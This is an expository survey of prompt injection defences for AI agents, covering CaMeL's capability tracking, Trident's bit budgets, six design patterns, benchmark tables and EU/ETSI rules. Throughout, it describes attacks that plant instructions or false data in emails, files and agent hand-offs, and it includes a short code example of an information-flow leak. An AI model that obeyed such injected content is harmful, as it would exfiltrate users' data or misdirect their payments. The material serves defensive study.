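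Much of this repeats the history of image classifiers. Developers can't write down a rule that separates good inputs from bad ones, defences look strong until somebody designs an attack specifically for them, and attacks made for one model often work on another. A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool. In the Shade tests without probes, Sonnet 5 resisted attacks far better than the larger Opus 5.

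Attacks have become easier to write. Fooling an image classifier usually took a program and some knowledge of machine learning, but a prompt injection can be a sentence in plain English. The argument that real attackers prefer simple tricks was a reason to worry less about adversarial examples, but it makes prompt injection more worrying.

Defenders also can no longer assume a limit on how much an attacker changes the input, which the proofs of robustness for images required. Someone who writes an email or a web page can put anything in it, so there is no obvious set of inputs for a proof to cover.

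The boundary between instructions and data is less clear than the comparison with SQL suggests. A database never needs to execute a customer's name as a command, but a user may tell an assistant to follow the instructions in an accountant's email, and a programming agent has to follow the setup instructions that come with a project. A model that ignored every instruction in a document would be useless for these tasks. An attacker also doesn't always need an instruction. If an email falsely states that a supplier has changed its bank account, an assistant that treats the email purely as data may still pay the wrong person.

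## Designing systems that stay safe when the model is fooled, 2023 to 2026

For years, most researchers tried to make models harder to fool. Since 2023, some designers have instead assumed that attackers will succeed and used ordinary code to limit the harm, as David C advises. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) make it a rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably secure while both the agents and their defences depend on today's language models.

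### Separating the planner from the reader

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed an early design in April 2023 that splits an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads emails, web pages or other outside material. The quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as `$summary1`, and the privileged model can have the software display `$summary1` to the user without seeing the text itself.

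An instruction hidden in an email can then fool only the quarantined model, which can't send or delete anything. But the quarantined model can still give a false answer, and the privileged model may act on it. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, pointed out this weakness and designed CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to deal with it.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the CaMeL paper's main example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

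The privileged model first turns the request into a program, written in a restricted version of Python. It sees the request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
title = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
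```

An interpreter then runs the program line by line. On the second and third lines it calls the quarantined model, which reads the notes and has to answer in a set format, such as an email address. The privileged model doesn't see the answers.

The interpreter also gives each value tags, called capabilities, that record its sources and who may read it. Because `address` came from `notes`, it is only as trustworthy as the notes, which other people may have edited.

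Before each action, ordinary code checks these tags against a policy. The policy for `send_email` might require that the user already trusts the recipient and that the recipient is allowed to read the attachment. If the check fails, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user to approve it.

If an attacker adds an instruction to the notes to delete the user's files, it has no effect because the program contains no step that deletes files. If the attacker replaces Bob's address, the quarantined model will return the false one. Willison's original design would then have sent the document to the attacker, but CaMeL's policy check stops the email because the address is unknown and came from an untrusted source. The attacker could also change the document's name so that Bob receives a salary list. CaMeL prevents this only if its tags record that Bob may not read the list.

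### What CaMeL does not guarantee

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that when the program is fixed in advance, untrusted data can still decide which branch runs but cannot add a new one. How much protection this gives depends on which branches the privileged model wrote. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL without its policy checks on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. In two trials, the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose any tool.

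False information is harder to stop than false instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supply misleading data without telling the model to do anything. The paper reports that they succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal policies. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file and an attacker has replaced the bill, the payment is still the action the user requested. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case.

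Keeping track of where values came from is also easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues describe a way to reveal whether a bank balance is above some threshold, based on an example from the 1970s. In outline:

```
rich = True
low = True
if balance > threshold: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email("outsider", "The balance is high")
```

If the balance is high, `low` becomes False and CaMeL marks it as secret. The program then skips the instruction that would change `rich`. CaMeL marks a variable only when the program runs an instruction that changes it, so `rich` stays unmarked and the email goes out. To exploit this, an attacker would first have to get the privileged model to write such a program, which is difficult when that model reads only the user's request. The example is therefore better evidence that CaMeL's tracking is imperfect than that an attack would be easy.

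CaMeL also trusts the user's request, although a user may have copied part of it from an attacker's website. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) adds that CaMeL doesn't check the final answer for harmful advice. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. If they are too strict, the assistant asks for approval so often that the user may start approving everything without reading it.

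### How much safety, and how many finished tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) added newly generated attacks and compared agents with and without CaMeL on three of the four kinds of task.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
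|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The completion rates come from runs without attacks, so they measure how much CaMeL reduces the system's usefulness to an honest user. The drop was smallest for the newest of the three models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar trend on a different benchmark, where CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Presumably, a better planner can write a working program more often without seeing the data first.

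Those runs left out CaMeL's policy checks. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, turning the checks on blocked every attack but cut task completion to 37.5%, about half the rate without them. The group's own agent, Randori, completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. Randori's planner can explicitly accept an untrusted value where a task needs one, but it must do so before reading any untrusted material. Both successful attacks used that exception by replacing a file whose payment instructions the user had asked the agent to follow.

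In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) show how much such results depend on the attacks used. They paired each of 40 AgentDojo office tasks with one attack. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent model, completed all the tasks and resisted all the attacks without any defence. They then rewrote the attacks so that they stayed on the user's topic, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an action instead of adding a new one. These attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against the undefended model and 2.5% against CaMeL, which finished only 27.5% of the tasks.

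With 40 cases, 2.5% is one successful attack. A defence that used another language model to find and remove injected instructions let three attacks through and kept completion at 90%. That difference is too small to show that CaMeL was safer in this test. But much of CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, an advantage that matters more against an attacker who can keep trying.

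### Guarantees that stop at the next agent

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and protecting each one separately is not enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The first agent read the applicant database, the second coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. An attacker had added to the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

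The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's privileged model read the attacker's instruction, added a step to its program and emailed the data.

The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and making the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the two channels. These tests also ran without policy checks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so its results don't measure the benefit of the new design.

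### When the plan depends on the email

A plan written in advance cannot handle a request such as "take care of what the caterer's email asks for", because the assistant has to read the email to find out what to do. *Trident* (2026) lets the planner learn a limited amount from such an email. A second model reads the email and answers the planner's questions by choosing from a short, fixed list of answers. A third model writes the security policies without seeing the email.

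Each answer uses up part of a budget, measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer costs one bit and a choice among four costs two. An attacker can also affect the planner by making a step fail, so *Trident* counts those signals against a second budget. If the budgets are β and σ, the attacker can choose among at most

2^(β+σ)

sequences of visible events, assuming that everything else stays the same. With budgets of six and two bits, that is 256. A proof in the checker Lean confirms the limit, which holds whatever the models do.

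Every action must also pass a fixed policy, because limiting the number of possible outcomes doesn't make each one harmless. In the paper's example, the agent may pay at most $5,000, and only to a supplier already on file. A forged email can't redirect the payment to a new account, but it could still inflate the bill to as much as $5,000.

*Trident* completed between 54% and 74% of 45 new tasks under attack, depending on the model. Many of these tasks depended on what the agent read. On average, *Trident* completed more tasks than CaMeL or any other defence compared. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the actions that needed approval.

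### Six patterns and what they cost

An application with a narrower job may need less machinery. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns and apply them to ten kinds of application. CaMeL is an example of the fifth pattern.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside data | Any request missing from the list |
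| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its actions before reading outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email | Changing course after reading |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Make its own document count as something it isn't | Tasks that need documents read together |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside data, and the planner handles its answers unseen | Make the reader return false values | Planning based on what the text contains |
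| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | Change the values that the program uses | Tasks that nobody can program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the first step, such as a database query | Replies that depend on the user's exact words |

A recruiter could use map-reduce to rank applications. A model would read each CV separately and return only a number, and ordinary code would sort the numbers. Hidden text in a CV could still raise that applicant's score, but it couldn't lower anyone else's or make the system send an email.

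Harmless-looking actions can also combine into harmful ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits to using only commands for searching and moving files. An injected instruction could still make it find private files and move them to a public network drive.

David C's advice on email from strangers comes from a rule that Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at in an online discussion. Under that rule, a model that reads something drops to the privileges of whoever wrote it. *ClawMMU* (2026) traces this kind of rule to a policy Biba published in 1977, in which any program that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted.

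The rule soon makes an assistant useless if it is applied strictly. After reading one stranger's email, the assistant could do only what that stranger is allowed to do for the rest of the day. Designers can avoid this by having a separate model read the email and then discarding that model's context. They also have to stop the email from affecting the assistant later through its memory, so *ClawMMU* gives each stored item the lowest authority of anything used to produce it.

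*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes a less drastic version, in which each source may fill in only certain parts of an action. For a payment, the user might have to choose the recipient, while the invoice could supply the reference number. No source can widen the permissions the user gave, and ordinary code makes the final decision.

### Screens, command lines and products in use

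Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because a web page can mix the site's own buttons with comments from strangers. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a design in which the privileged model writes a plan with branches for what might appear, while a quarantined model looks at the screen. A further check compares different readings of the screen and stops the agent if it finds signs of an attack.

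*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) instead hides everything on the screen from the privileged model except the parts that the software labels as trusted. A labeling error can hide a genuine button, which makes the agent less useful, or reveal a stranger's comment, which breaks the guarantee. Safety then depends on the accuracy of the labels, which an attacker can also try to defeat.

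*INFUSE* (2026) tested two defenses on command lines. One was a simplified control based on CaMeL's principle, and the other was a version of Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tools. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent also cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where this was measured. The results don't apply to CaMeL or Progent in general because the researchers had adapted both systems for the test.

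These evaluations used test environments, not products with customers. Willison (2026) discusses Johann Rehberger's August attack on Claude Code, a programming agent already in use. The safety classifier let a malicious program start, then blocked Claude's own attempt to stop it. Willison agrees with Rehberger that people should run such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or private keys. This simpler defense doesn't stop the agent from damaging the project inside the sandbox, but it limits what an attacker can reach.

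GitHub set a similar limit when it stopped Copilot Chat from displaying images, but users can't make most such changes themselves. Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that neither CaMeL nor the six patterns help end users.

### What official texts require

In November 2023, the British and American cybersecurity agencies and partners in other countries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The agencies advised developers to consider security during design, development, deployment and operation, but the guidelines are not binding.

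NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary. It mainly defines attacks and describes possible defences, but it also suggests that designers assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted input.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned this sort of advice into more specific requirements. Its specification TS 104 223 (ETSI, 2025), published in April 2025, sets out 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. The European standard EN 304 223 succeeded it in December. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that the new standard builds on the 2023 guidelines and a British government code of practice.

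The ETSI standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers and operators to ensure their systems can withstand adversarial attacks. They must also give a system only the permissions it needs, an application of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege. If developers can't resolve a threat, they must tell the operators, who must tell the users.

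Nobody knows how to fully meet the first requirement for a model that reads untrusted input. According to the standard, a higher level of risk will remain despite the controls. An auditor can check an agent's permissions much more easily than its ability to withstand every attack.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies do not have to follow the standard unless a contract or law requires it. The standard's entry in the Estonian standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation.

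Article 15 of the EU AI Act will be binding, but only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a phrase close to Goodfellow's definition of an adversarial example. The article doesn't require that every attack fail.

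As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act a few days earlier to delay them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including Article 15. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, as 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028.

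The recruiter's CV sorter would probably fall under the earlier date, while an ordinary email assistant may not count as high-risk. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) says the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish the Act's technical standards. A company that follows them will be presumed to comply, so those standards will largely determine what Article 15 means in practice.

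### A new design around an old component

CaMeL is in one sense a retrofit, because it adds protection around a language model that mixes instructions and data. Companies had already put such models into products used by millions of people. But a developer starting a new agent can choose the structure around the model before anyone depends on the agent, which is what Goodfellow meant by building security in early.

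Researchers had studied capabilities and the tracking of untrusted data since the 1970s, and Willison described the two-model design in 2023, before most of today's agents existed. Developers had no effective protection against adversarial images, but they could partly protect agents with these methods. Many released general-purpose agents without them.

Separating instructions from data in an existing system takes some ordinary engineering. CaMeL needs the format of each tool's output before the tool runs, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add those formats to the tools' documentation. A company can do that for its own product without waiting for the rest of the industry, much as Google could start writing Rust. Connections between agents from different companies may be harder to change, because both sides have to keep instructions and data apart. The larger obstacle may be that users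 already rely on assistants that follow whatever instructions an email contains.

### When the answer is the harm

An image classifier already has many of the features these designs try to create. Like the quarantined model, it has no tools and can only return an answer from a fixed list. If a sign classifier distinguishes 64 signs, each answer carries at most six bits. That limit would leave an attacker little room to influence an agent's planner, but it doesn't protect a car, because one wrong answer is enough to make the car miss a stop sign.

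Language models have the same problem when their job is to judge something. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls it judgment manipulation and gives the example of an agent that reviews a scientific paper. The agent has to read the paper, and the text can bias its verdict without containing any instruction. The proposed requirement is that irrelevant changes to the text should not affect the decision. The system around the model can't meet this requirement alone, because the model itself has to be robust.

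A designer can still reduce how much depends on one answer from the model. A car with a map of known stop signs could stop if either the map or the camera reports one, so stickers on a mapped sign would not be enough to make it drive through. But the map won't show a sign that a road crew put up that morning, so the camera is the only protection there. The rule also lets an attacker stop the car by projecting a picture of a stop sign where there isn't one.
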